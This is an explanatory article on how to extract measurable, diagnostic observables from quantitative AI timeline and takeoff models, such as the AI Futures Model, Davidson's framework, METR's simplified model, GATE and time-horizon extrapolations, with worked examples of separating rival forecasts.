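# Extracting diagnostic observables from quantitative AI takeoff and timeline models

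## What the models predict and what can be observed

Quantitative models of AI progress use equations to turn assumptions about computing power, research labour and diminishing returns into dates. A timeline model gives dates for AI milestones, such as the full automation of coding. A takeoff model describes how fast AI improves once it contributes heavily to its own development. Some models do both. Their results vary widely, often for reasons other than new facts about AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the median date for fully automated coding three to five years later than the model the forecasting group had used eight months earlier. Most of the shift came from changing how the model represents AI's effect on the speed of research, and less of it came from new observations.

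Two people can disagree by that much while agreeing completely about present AI. Suppose that in August 2026 forecasters A and B both think AI makes software engineers at the leading companies twice as fast. Both also accept a simple model that the AI Futures Project published that month. In this model, the speed-up minus 1 grows exponentially, and AI can take over coding altogether once the speed-up reaches about 20x, which is a large step towards automated AI research. A thinks the speed-up minus 1 doubles every 5 months, the median estimate of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters. B thinks it doubles every 19 months. It has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, so A expects automated coding in May 2028 and B expects it in May 2033.

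Measuring the speed-up next year would be a good way to tell A and B apart. By August 2027 it should be 6.3x if A is right and 2.5x if B is right. An accurate enough measurement that summer would settle most of the disagreement nine months before A's predicted date and nearly six years before B's.

### Effective compute

Most of the models measure AI progress in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI. Software efficiency is the capability a developer gets from each operation, and better algorithms raise it.

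Suppose a company trains an AI this year and a successor next year, using 2.6 times the training compute and algorithms that get 5 times as much out of each operation. The successor has 2.6 × 5 = 13 times the effective compute, meaning that the company would need 13 times this year's training compute to match it with this year's algorithms. These are the 2026 growth rates in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. On a logarithmic scale, better algorithms account for a little over 60 percent of the growth in effective compute.

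Effective compute can't be measured directly, because judging whether systems "match" requires a measure of capability. The AI Futures Project therefore now displays its results on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Its model assumes that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points. In August 2026 the model put the leading AI at 161, rising by 15 points a year. Anthropic keeps an internal version of the index, called AECI.

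Software efficiency can also vary with the size of the training run, although the multiplication treats it as a single number. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which an algorithm improves efficiency by only 1.1x in a training run of 10^20 operations but by 4x in a run of 10^25. The "5 times" above therefore depends on the size of the run the company uses for the comparison. Davidson guesses that the distortion is small, given how companies probably make the comparison.

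### The feedback loop

AI companies use AI to build better AI, and takeoff models describe what follows. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes this as a loop with three links: more capable AI adds to a company's research labour, more labour adds to its total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI.

Any of the links can be weak. How much labour AI adds depends on the automation fraction, f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. If humans must still do the rest and are the bottleneck, labour rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f), so automating half the tasks doubles it and automating 90 percent multiplies it by ten. The compute requirement is the effective compute at which an AI could automate a stated share of AI research. The automation velocity, v, is how quickly f rises as effective compute grows.

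Extra labour may achieve little without enough computing power, because researchers test their ideas by running experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, says that neither labour nor computing power is much use without the other. Lastly, returns diminish because researchers make the easy improvements first. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that faster progress uses these up faster, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

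The loop speeds up or fades out depending on how these strengths compare, and simulated futures from the AI Futures Model include both a takeoff lasting months and one that stalls until more computing power arrives. A short timeline and a fast takeoff are therefore separate claims. In response to the same news from Anthropic in late 2026, Davidson updated strongly towards early automation of AI research, but only moderately towards progress continuing to accelerate afterwards.

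### Parameters, observables and milestones

A parameter is a number that the modeller feeds into the model, such as the strength of diminishing returns. An observable is a quantity that the model predicts and someone could measure before the outcome arrives. One example is the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes with 50% success, measured by how long a human expert would need. A milestone is an event that the model dates. A and B disagree about the Automated Coder (AC), an AI good enough at coding that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A later milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). Roughly, a company would prefer this AI working alone to a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

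The date of a milestone is useless as an early sign because it becomes known only when the milestone arrives. If B is right, A can keep forecasting May 2028 until that month comes. Forecasts of the date do change in the meantime, but they are outputs, which change because their inputs have. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's median for AC had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. Over that period he had shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, largely because of new measurements. He had also cut the time horizon he thought an AC needs, at an 80 percent success rate, from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him.

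Parameters matter from the start, but hardly anyone can measure them. The AI Futures Project says that data support only some of the values in its model and that the rest are intuitive guesses. These guesses can greatly change the forecast. According to METR, the parameter that sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier could by itself move AC from 2028 to 2049.

A modeller usually has to infer a parameter, such as the automation velocity v, from observables. In METR's simpler model, effective compute must grow by a factor of e^(1/v) for the automation fraction f to go from 50 to 73 percent. METR guessed that 1/v lies between 1.5 and 4.2, so the factor lies between 4.5 and 67. At 13-fold growth a year, that would take between 7 and 20 months. If one study found that AI had doubled research labour, and a second study a year later found a factor of 3.7, the 1/(1 − f) rule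 would give f = 0.5 and f = 0.73. If effective compute grew 13-fold in between, 1/v would be ln 13, or about 2.6. This inference depends on the model being right, however. If AI can partly stand in for humans on the remaining tasks, the 1/(1 − f) rule is wrong, and so is the inferred velocity.

Policy proposals do not always make this distinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, advises governments to tie their plans to observable triggers. One example is an AI that completes software projects of several weeks on its own, which an evaluator can test. Another is AI having substantially automated more than half of AI research. This second trigger is a threshold for f, so people would first have to agree on how to infer f.

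### Three measures of speed-up

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up coding work. Researcher uplift is the factor by which it speeds up a researcher's work overall, including non-coding work. AI-driven acceleration is the factor by which AI raises the pace of overall AI progress above its historical rate. Most misreadings of the evidence happen because people confuse these measures, since a large coding uplift can occur alongside a small acceleration.

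This worked example comes mostly from Kwa (2026), a METR researcher. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the new code is as good as the old, coding uplift is 8x. A standard economic formula raises this uplift to the power of coding's share of the work. If researchers still spend half their time coding, as they did before AI, and AI does nothing for the other half, researcher uplift is 8^0.5, or 2.8x. Research also needs computing power for experiments. If labour has an exponent of 0.55, an estimate Kwa takes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8.

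Cotra points out that this kind of research improves software efficiency, while training compute grows at its own pace. The growth rates used earlier were 5x a year for software and 2.6x for training compute. At those rates, if eight times as much code raises software progress to 1.8 times its old speed, effective compute grows only about 1.5 times as fast as before.

Along the same chain, a small acceleration in overall progress implies a very large uplift in research labour. Cotra estimates that to double overall progress, AI would have to speed up research labour by 4 to 9 times at first, and perhaps 10 times once the easy improvements have gone. Kwa's figure for a doubling is only about 3.5, largely because his calculation leaves out training compute. This is why Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, warn that a 1.7x AI-driven acceleration does not mean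 employees are 1.7 times as productive. They derived the 1.7x figure from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and their most aggressive forecast had given it a chance of under 4 percent.

Surveys and experiments need the same care, because their results depend on what is measured and on the baseline. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI, the median participant reported working 3 times as fast, but estimated that the value of the work rose by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with an AI model assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with the older Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. This is the gain over using an older model,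 which would differ from the gain over working without AI.

### What makes an observable diagnostic

A diagnostic observable has to pass three tests.

An observable can test a model only if the model predicts it. METR's simpler model does not contain the time horizon, so a new time-horizon result cannot count for or against any of its runs. The AI Futures Model did not include revenue until August 2026, when the group added a curve in which a leading company's revenue grows exponentially with the ECI. Until then revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, but the group expected a slowdown and set its median estimates of current growth at a factor of 5 to 7 per year. The link between the ECI and revenue is loose because profit margins and the share of computing power that goes to customers also affect revenue.

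A diagnostic observable must have different values under rival settings, which are sets of parameter values that fit the present about equally well but imply different futures, like A's 5 months and B's 19. Training compute usually fails this requirement. In METR's simpler model it is an input, so two runs that differ only in automation velocity have identical training compute in every year, and measuring it more precisely would not help distinguish them.

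The difference must also exceed the measurement error, which is a problem for using coding uplift to distinguish A from B. When the AI Futures Project estimated present coding uplift, it had to reconcile a METR study that found 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought too low, with an Anthropic staff survey that averaged 4x. Around a central guess of 2x, these figures imply an error of roughly a factor of two in either direction. With that error, A's 6.3x for August 2027 could be measured as anything from 3.1x to 12.6x, and B's 2.5x as anything from 1.3x to 5.1x, so a measurement of 4x would be consistent with both.

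The separation date is the first date at which an observable's predictions under rival settings differ by a stated multiple of its measurement error. At a multiple of two, the error bands just stop overlapping. If the error is a factor of two, the predictions have to be a factor of four apart, which happens after 17 months, in January 2028, only four months before the Automated Coder arrives in A's forecast. With the same forecasts, an instrument accurate to a factor of 1.25 would bring the separation date forward ten months, to March 2027. An observable on which the rival settings differ only slightly can therefore distinguish them sooner than one on which they differ greatly, if it can be measured accurately enough.

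### The procedure

The work goes in this order:

1. Choose a model. It has to contain the outcome in dispute and to predict at least some quantities that people can measure.
2. Set rival runs. The modeller looks for parameter values that agree with present evidence and disagree about the future, and runs the model under each set.
3. Rank the observables by separation date, earliest first. This comes before any measuring because good measurements are slow and may require access to a company's internal data.
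4. Measure the observable at the top of the list, making sure that it is the quantity in the model and not a relative of it, such as coding uplift in place of researcher uplift.
5. Update the model. With a large set of simulated futures, the simplest way is filtering: keep only those that match the measurement, and read the forecast from what remains. If almost none match, the fault may lie in the equations and not in the parameter values.

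## Choosing a compute-centric takeoff model

In a compute-centric model, what AI can do depends on effective compute. Forecasting a milestone therefore requires estimating how much effective compute the milestone needs and how fast effective compute will grow. The models below all include the feedback loop between AI and AI research, but they differ in how much else they include. This matters because people can use a model to analyze a disagreement only if one of its parameters represents what they disagree about.

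### Davidson's framework

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. Davidson weights tasks by their economic value in 2020, and "readily" means that organisations could profitably switch to AI within a year. An earlier report by Ajeya Cotra estimated when someone could afford to train an AI that could automate all of these tasks. Davidson also modelled the period before then, when AI can already do some of the work of improving AI.

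The resulting Full Takeoff Model splits training compute into hardware and money:

effective compute = software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent

It then repeats five steps for each period of simulated time.

1. Multiply the three factors to get the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. Read off the share of tasks that AI can do. In Davidson's best guess this is 20 percent at 10^32 operations and 100 percent at 10^36, assuming 2020 algorithms.
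3. Calculate how much AI adds to three kinds of output: goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each has its own equation combining capital, human labour and effective compute, as *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out.
4. Turn the research into better hardware and software. Each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research gives about five doublings of operations per dollar. For software, it gives only about 1.25 doublings of efficiency.
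5. Work out how much of the larger economy goes into training and research, and start again.

Step 3 needs a rule for partial automation. Automating a share x of tasks raises output by at least the familiar factor of 1/(1 − x). Output can rise further, because the AIs on the automated tasks will soon do far more work than the humans they replaced, and plenty of one kind of work can partly make up for a shortage of another. The upper limit is

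1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

where ρ is a negative number describing how well tasks substitute for each other. The further below zero it lies, the less they do. At Davidson's value of −0.5 the exponent is 3, so automating half of all tasks raises output by between 2 and 8 times.

Humans and AIs can't do some tasks, which need machines. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI labour without extra machines would multiply world output by only about 6, and the pace of hardware research by about 100. In software research, computing power for experiments plays the role of machines.

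Investment grows faster after what Davidson calls "wake up", when companies and governments grasp what AI is worth. In the model this happens once AI could automate 6 percent of tasks. From then on, the human labour and capital in hardware research grow by 17 percent a year, up from 4 percent, and the share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run triples each year until it hits a ceiling. Davidson set these rates by hand, partly by analogy with American defence and space research after the Second World War, and calls the assumptions "hacky".

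With his best-guess values, takeoff would last about 12 years if only human investment grew. Help from AI cuts this to about 5 years.

The model outputs operations per dollar, software efficiency, spending on training runs and world output, all of which people can at least estimate. Between ten and five years before full automation in the median simulation, the doubling time of operations per dollar falls only from 3.1 years to 2.7, and that of software efficiency from 2.9 to 2.4. The doubling time of world output falls much more, from 21 years to 8. Economic growth is a less reliable early sign than these figures suggest, because the model leaves out the delay between developing an AI and putting it to use. Davidson warns that its growth figures are therefore too high. Ordinary growth in the world economy would thus be weak evidence against an approaching takeoff.

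The framework covers hardware and the economy, so it can represent disputes about whether better chips will contribute to takeoff, how fast investment will rise, and how much a shortage of machines will slow progress. It does not model particular abilities such as deception or persuasion, and it assumes that data is never scarce.

Its default inputs are also out of date. Davidson assumed that software efficiency doubles every two and a half years, or grows 1.3x a year, whereas METR's simpler model starts with growth of 5x a year in 2026. According to the AI Futures Project, the model originally predicted human-level AI in 2040, and newer data on compute and algorithms bring this forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The inputs therefore need replacing before the model is used today, and Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* provides a website for doing so.

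### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model covers the software research of one leading company, with the company's computing power and human workforce as inputs. It leaves out hardware research and the wider economy, but it describes in much more detail how the software research gets done.

Its main addition is to separate coding from research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. The forecast therefore has three stages. The first ends with the Automated Coder, when AI has taken over coding. The second ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, when AI's research taste has caught up with the best human's. The third is the intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself without needing human researchers, up to superintelligence and the limits of what is possible. The group usually measures takeoff from the Automated Coder to superintelligence,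 so its durations are not comparable with Davidson's.

The same equations apply throughout. Thomas Kwa summarised them in a comment on the forum version of the launch post, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

The calculation starts with coding labour. The fraction of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. By default, the curve levels off at 105 percent so that it passes 100 percent at a definite point, when AI can do all coding. AI also keeps getting more efficient at each task after first automating it. The model adds up labour across tasks with the same kind of formula as Davidson's, but with ρ = −2, so tasks substitute for each other less. The exponent in the upper limit is therefore 1.5, so automating half of coding multiplies coding labour by at most 2.8.

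Nearly three times as many coders do not work nearly three times as fast, because they have to divide up the work. The model therefore takes roughly the square root, which turns 2.8 into 1.7. It combines this adjusted labour, H, with the computing power available for experiments, K, after diminishing returns:

experiment throughput = (a·K^r + (1 − a)·H^r)^(1/r)

Here a is a weight between 0 and 1, and r is about −0.155. Because r is negative, throughput cannot exceed a^(1/r)·K, however large H becomes. Someone who believes that a shortage of computing power will hold back automated research is in effect arguing that this ceiling is low. The group's 90 percent interval for the speed of research with unlimited coding labour ran from 2 to 201, which is wide enough to include both low and high ceilings.

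The model then multiplies throughput by research taste. The median human researcher has a taste of 1, and the top researcher in a thousand has a taste of 3.7, which means they get 3.7 times as much value from the same experiments. AI's taste rises as a power of effective compute. The company replaces its weakest researchers as AI overtakes them, so its average taste improves slowly at first and quickly once AI is better than all of them.

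The last step is

S′ = S^(1 − β) × taste × throughput

where S is software efficiency, S′ is the rate at which it improves, and β describes how much harder improvements get as S rises. Higher software efficiency then feeds back into coding and taste through effective compute.

In the third stage, the outcome depends largely on whether m, the number of times AI's taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, is greater than β. If only software improves, taste grows as S^m and the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(m − β), so better taste alone accelerates progress if m is greater than β. With the median values of December 2025, m was 0.248 and β was 0.315. Each doubling of research speed would then take 2^(β/m − 1), or about 1.2, times as long as the one before, and a fast takeoff would also require more computing power or better coding. In 38 percent of the simulations, m was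 greater than β.

Because the model includes all three stages, evidence about coding can change its forecast of what comes later. A strong version of this acceleration, in which each doubling takes less than 0.7 times as long as the last, occurred in 17 percent of all simulations and in 35 percent of those that reached a superhuman coder, a somewhat more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, in 2027. Part of this link comes from parameters that matter both before and after the milestone. The rest comes from the group's assumption that fast improvement in coding tends to go with fast improvement in taste. For someone who doubts that correlation, a coding measurement is weaker evidence about takeoff than the model implies.

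*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) revised the model that August. Users can now derive the compute requirement for the Automated Coder from coding uplift or revenue, as well as from the time horizon. The revised model also simulates the training of the leading AI. In the first version, a better algorithm made AI more capable immediately. Now the company has to train an AI with it first, which makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs rarer. This change also lets users test policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development.

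Research taste is becoming easier to measure. For the first version, the group used the speed at which AI had passed through the human range on other measures to estimate how fast its taste would improve. By August 2026, P-Zero Research was testing taste directly, and in its preliminary results Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers. The AI Futures Project reports that Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, raised his estimate of the rate of improvement by about a tenth because of this work.

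Of the models here, this one outputs the most quantities that bear on AI research: coding uplift, research taste, the capabilities index, the time horizon, revenue and the pace of overall progress. Some published statistics resemble these outputs but measure something different. Kwa noted that Ryan Greenblatt believed AI was already writing over 70 percent of Anthropic's code in October 2025, most of it low-value. The model doesn't track code that companies write with AI but wouldn't have bothered to write before, so the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of the share of coding tasks automated.

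The model's omission of hardware matters most for takeoff. The model gives a 43 percent probability of getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years, which Lifland raised to 60 percent in December 2025. He made the adjustment this large mainly because the model omits the automation of chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy. Davidson's framework has parameters for these, so two people who disagree about them are better off comparing parameter values there than adjusting a forecast by hand.

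### Kwa's eight-parameter model

The first version of the AI Futures Model had 33 parameters. In February 2026 METR published a version that Kwa had cut down to eight. It consists of two equations:

S′ = (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v(log CS − log E))

The first gives the rate at which software efficiency improves, and the second gives the share of AI research that AI can do.

| Symbol | Meaning | Published value or range |
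|---|---|---|
| S | Software efficiency | Growing 5x a year in January 2026 |
| S′ | The rate at which S increases | Calculated |
| L | Human research labour | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| C | Computing power | Grows 2.6x a year until 2029; growth then slows from 2x a year in 2030 to 1.25x in 2058 |
| f | Automation fraction | 0.25 to 0.5 in January 2026 |
| α | How much extra labour speeds up research | α/(α + ζ) is 0.12 to 0.35 |
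| ζ | How much extra computing power speeds up research | α + ζ is 0.8 to 1 |
| β | How quickly software gets harder to improve | 0.3 to 1 |
| v | Automation velocity | 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2 |
| E | Compute requirement for automating half of AI research | Follows from f, v and present effective compute |
| σ | The logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1 | Fixed |

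Kwa calls the values "basically educated guesses", taken from other models and from asking around. Each simulation draws them independently from their ranges.

AI's own labour doesn't appear in the equations, because the model assumes that humans are always the bottleneck.

This example applies the first equation to a single year, with α = 0.2, ζ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, all within the published ranges, and f held constant. Computing power grows 2.6x, which multiplies research output by 2.6^0.7, or 1.95. Human labour doubles, which multiplies it by 2^0.2, or 1.15. Together they make research output 2.24 times as large. Software efficiency grows 5x over the same year, which makes the next improvement of the same proportion 5^0.5, or 2.24, times as hard. The two effects cancel, so software keeps improving at 5x a year.

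If f rises from 50 to 73 percent, labour per remaining task goes up by a factor of 1.86, but research output rises by a factor of only 1.86^0.2, or 1.13. Software efficiency would then grow about 6.2x a year instead of 5x. Even going from no automation to 90 percent multiplies research output by only 1.6, which is less than one year's growth in computing power. Progress in the model therefore depends heavily on more computing power until automation is nearly complete.

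The second equation links where AI is now to how far it has to go, the two unknowns in most timeline disputes. If f was 0.5 in January 2026, the best AI had already reached E. If f was 0.25 and 1/v is 2.6, E was 17 times present effective compute, a level that 13-fold annual growth would reach in a little over a year.

The median simulation reaches 99 percent automation in 2032. By 2035, research output is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level in most simulations. The model outputs f, software efficiency, effective compute, research output, and computing power per human or AI worker. Computing power per worker falls in simulations where automation is fast and stays about flat where automation reaches 99 percent around 2034. The model calculates this ratio from f, so it adds no independent evidence.

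### What the simplification costs

Removing the time horizon eliminated a parameter that could shift the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder by two decades, but the modeller now has to supply the growth of software efficiency directly. METR measures time horizons regularly, though they are hard to interpret for projects lasting years. Software efficiency growth has a clear role in the equations, but nobody measures it well, and Kwa lists the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of the two main uncertainties in the forecast.

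Kwa also removed substitution between tasks, so that AI's surplus work on automated tasks can never make up for a shortage of human work on the others. This changes what a measured speed-up implies about automation, as the upper-limit formula shows:

| Share of tasks automated | No substitution (Kwa) | ρ = −2 (AI Futures Model) | ρ = −0.5 (Davidson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2x | up to 2.8x | up to 8x |
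| 90% | 10x | up to 32x | up to 1,000x |

Suppose again that one study finds AI has doubled research labour and another, a year later, finds a factor of 3.7. Without substitution, f has risen from 0.50 to 0.73. If ρ is −2 and AI labour on the automated tasks is plentiful, f has risen from 0.37 to 0.58. These estimates of f differ a lot, but the inferred value of 1/v is similar, at 2.6 in the first case and 3.0 in the second. Kwa's model may therefore be quite good for estimating the automation velocity from repeated studies even if it is wrong about substitution, but it is less reliable for estimating how much of AI research AI can do today.

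Without full automation, f approaches 100 percent but never reaches it. The remaining human tasks always limit progress on the rest, and the model has no exact equivalent of the Automated Coder, so the user has to pick a substitute threshold, such as f = 99 percent. With 1/v at 2.6 and effective compute growing 13-fold a year, going from 99 to 99.9 percent would take another 2.3 years. Growth would probably be faster by then, but two people could still seem to disagree by a year or more only because they chose different thresholds.

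Leaving out research taste removes about six parameters, but it limits the model more than any other simplification. Kwa treats the early forms of taste as part of the planning that coding involves and ignores the later ones, so nothing in the equations makes an AI better than the best humans at choosing experiments. People who agree about coding but disagree about m would get identical runs. The model can estimate when AI will take over AI research, but it can't forecast the takeoff afterwards. Kwa says that takeoff could be faster than the model predicts if superhuman taste makes research far more efficient.

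One other change pushes towards earlier dates. The AI Futures Model caps research speed for a fixed amount of computing power, whereas in Kwa's model enough labour could in principle speed up research without limit. Kwa argues that this hardly matters because the ratio of labour to computing power changes by a factor of only 10 to 100 during the period in question. That is reasonable when humans are always the bottleneck, but in a model where AI can take over all coding, labour can grow much more and the cap becomes important.

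Kwa concluded that the larger model's results are "fairly robust to simplifications". However, the two models are not independent, because Kwa took the long-run growth of computing power from the AI Futures Model and many of his other guesses from existing models. An error in the shared inputs would affect both. He also thought that testing the equations on data from before 2026 was infeasible, because there had been so little automation to explain.

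### When the wider economy matters

Neither Kwa's model nor the AI Futures Model lets AI's profits pay for more chips. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is the better choice for disputes that depend on this feedback. It links investment to effective compute, effective compute to the automation of jobs, automation to economic output, and output back to investment. Davidson set the growth of investment by hand, whereas GATE calculates it by finding the path of saving and spending that gives people the most valuable consumption over time. Greenblatt, who reviewed the paper, thought it handled the step from AI earnings to new chip factories better than earlier models, including Davidson's.

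The outputs are economic growth, consumption, investment, the share of tasks automated, and the split of computing power between training AI and running it. Epoch AI reports that growth during automation is 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 percent a year.

Although investment is the easiest of these to observe, it is also the hardest to interpret. By default, GATE assumes a planner who knows in advance how AI will develop, so if companies invest less than it predicts, automation may need more effective compute than the user assumed, or investors may just be uncertain. An optional setting in which investors learn over time helps distinguish these explanations. GATE is also a poor guide to what happens after full automation. Training is useful in the model mainly because it automates more tasks, so the compute devoted to training drops to zero once every task is automated. Epoch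 AI says the model's predictions are not Epoch's own forecasts.

### Detail and transparency

The AI Futures Model is hard to check from outside. Kwa could not find all its equations in one place, and felt he understood it decently only after talking with two of the modellers for about an hour. The website makes checking easier by providing sliders for the five most influential parameters. Kwa's own model took about 15 hours to build and write up, and a reader can check a year of its output with a calculator.

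Detail also makes surprises harder to explain, because more combinations of parameters can produce the same number. AI progress might be faster than expected because AI has automated more coding, because its research taste is better, or because experiments need less computing power. When Lifland and colleagues looked into why their model had given the acceleration at Anthropic such a low probability, they found several candidate explanations and could not reach a strong conclusion. Kwa's model would allow fewer explanations, but research taste could not be one of them, even if it were the real cause.

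A sensible approach is to start with the smallest model that includes the disputed parameter and a measurable output that depends on it. The modeller can then restore the omitted parts, or repeat the exercise in a larger model, to check whether the same observable still separates the two sides. This check matters especially for takeoff. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than evidence about parameter values. People who disagree about the equations need to run two models, because no choice of parameters in one model will represent both views.

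| Question in dispute | Suitable model | Observables it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI do nearly all AI research? | Kwa's model | Automation fraction, software efficiency, effective compute |
| How quickly does automation rise with effective compute? | Kwa's model | Change in the automation fraction, inferred from repeated studies of researcher uplift |
| When will AI take over all coding? | AI Futures Model | Coding uplift, time horizon, capabilities index, revenue |
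| Will a shortage of computing power hold back automated research? | AI Futures Model | Pace of overall progress compared with coding uplift |
| Will progress accelerate or fade after AI takes over coding? | AI Futures Model | Research taste, AI-driven acceleration |
| How much will better chips add to takeoff? | Davidson's framework | Operations per dollar, spending on hardware research and training runs |
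| Will AI's earnings pay for ever more computing power? | GATE | Economic growth, investment, split of computing power between training and use |

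## Choosing a model that extrapolates a trend

A simpler kind of timeline model leaves out research labour, experiments and diminishing returns. The modeller takes a quantity that people already measure, assumes a rule for how it grows, and works out when it will reach the level an Automated Coder would need. If the quantity doubles every T months, then

months until the threshold = T × log2(threshold / present value)

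With only three inputs, two forecasters can quickly find out which one they disagree about. But the formula doesn't include a cause of the growth, so it can't predict a change in the rate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how quickly such a forecast can go wrong. On 14 January, Cotra extended the trend in METR's time horizon, added a little for a possible speed-up, and put her median for the end of 2026 at 24 hours. METR soon estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from about 5 for a model released two and a half months earlier. By early March, her guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours.

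### Extending the time horizon

METR finds an AI's time horizon by fitting a logistic curve to the AI's chance of success against the length of METR's software tasks (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). METR (2026) stressed in January that the horizon is not how long an AI can work alone. AI usually finishes the tasks it can solve much faster than a human would.

If the doubling time stays constant, a horizon of H hours becomes H × 2^(t/T) after t months. If each doubling instead takes r times as long as the last, the first n doublings take T(1 − r^n)/(1 − r) months. Solving for n gives

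n = ln(1 − (1 − r)t/T) / ln r

and the horizon is H × 2^n. When r is below 1, forecasters call the growth superexponential. This table starts at 16 hours:

| Months from now | First doubling takes 4 months, each later one 10% less | Every doubling takes 4 months | Every doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47 hours | 45 hours | 29 hours |
| 12 | 167 hours | 128 hours | 53 hours |
| 18 | 820 hours | 360 hours | 95 hours |
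| 24 | 6,600 hours | 1,024 hours | 170 hours |

The last column represents a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, suggests that horizons grew unusually fast in 2024 and 2025 because companies were scaling up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Its author's best guess was that growth would return to the older 7-month doubling in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizable share of computing power.

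METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was 16 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The lower bound is nearly a factor of two below the estimate, and the upper bound is a factor of 3.4 above it. With the same proportions, an estimate of 128 hours a year later would have an interval of 68 to 440 hours, which easily includes the 167 hours on the accelerating curve.

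If the horizon follows the accelerating curve, a METR estimate that lands on it would rule out the constant 4-month curve only after about 16 months. Ruling out the accelerating curve would take about 21 months if the horizon follows the constant one. The intervals for the two curves stop overlapping at 24 months, when the accelerating curve has passed three working years and the Automated Coder might already exist.

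More precise measurements would help, but they are hard to get because there are fewer and fewer tasks that AI can't do. The task suite in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and METR had timed humans on only five of them. The interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon was 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, its horizon estimates for recent models fell by up to 20 percent, while those for earlier models changed less. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

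The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would shift the forecast by about five months at a 4-month doubling time. The choice of tasks affects the growth rate more than uncertainty in the human times does. When METR updated its task suite, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Counting only models since 2024 gives 89 days.

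### The dispute over the curve

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published a timeline model alongside *AI 2027*, its scenario of very fast AI progress. The model gave 45 percent weight to a superexponential curve, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the last. The curve started with a horizon of 15 minutes at 80 percent success and a doubling time of 4.5 months.

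Two months later titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, published a long critique. With r below 1, infinitely many doublings take only T/(1 − r) months, or 45 with these values. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon on the same date whether it starts at 15 minutes or at 15 nanoseconds. Titotal thought the forecasters had given little justification for such an odd curve, and objected that they had fixed the 10 percent with no uncertainty. The data could not justify the choice of curve either. Titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three parameters, to METR's measurements, and they fit almost equally well. By 2030, however, one reaches an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

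The forecasters agreed that many curves fit the data, and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. Fixing these and the problems another critic had found moved Lifland's median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 in the time-horizon version of the model. The forecasters rejected the objection about nanoseconds, arguing that the difficulty of the next doubling depends on how capable the AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also make the first doubling take longer.

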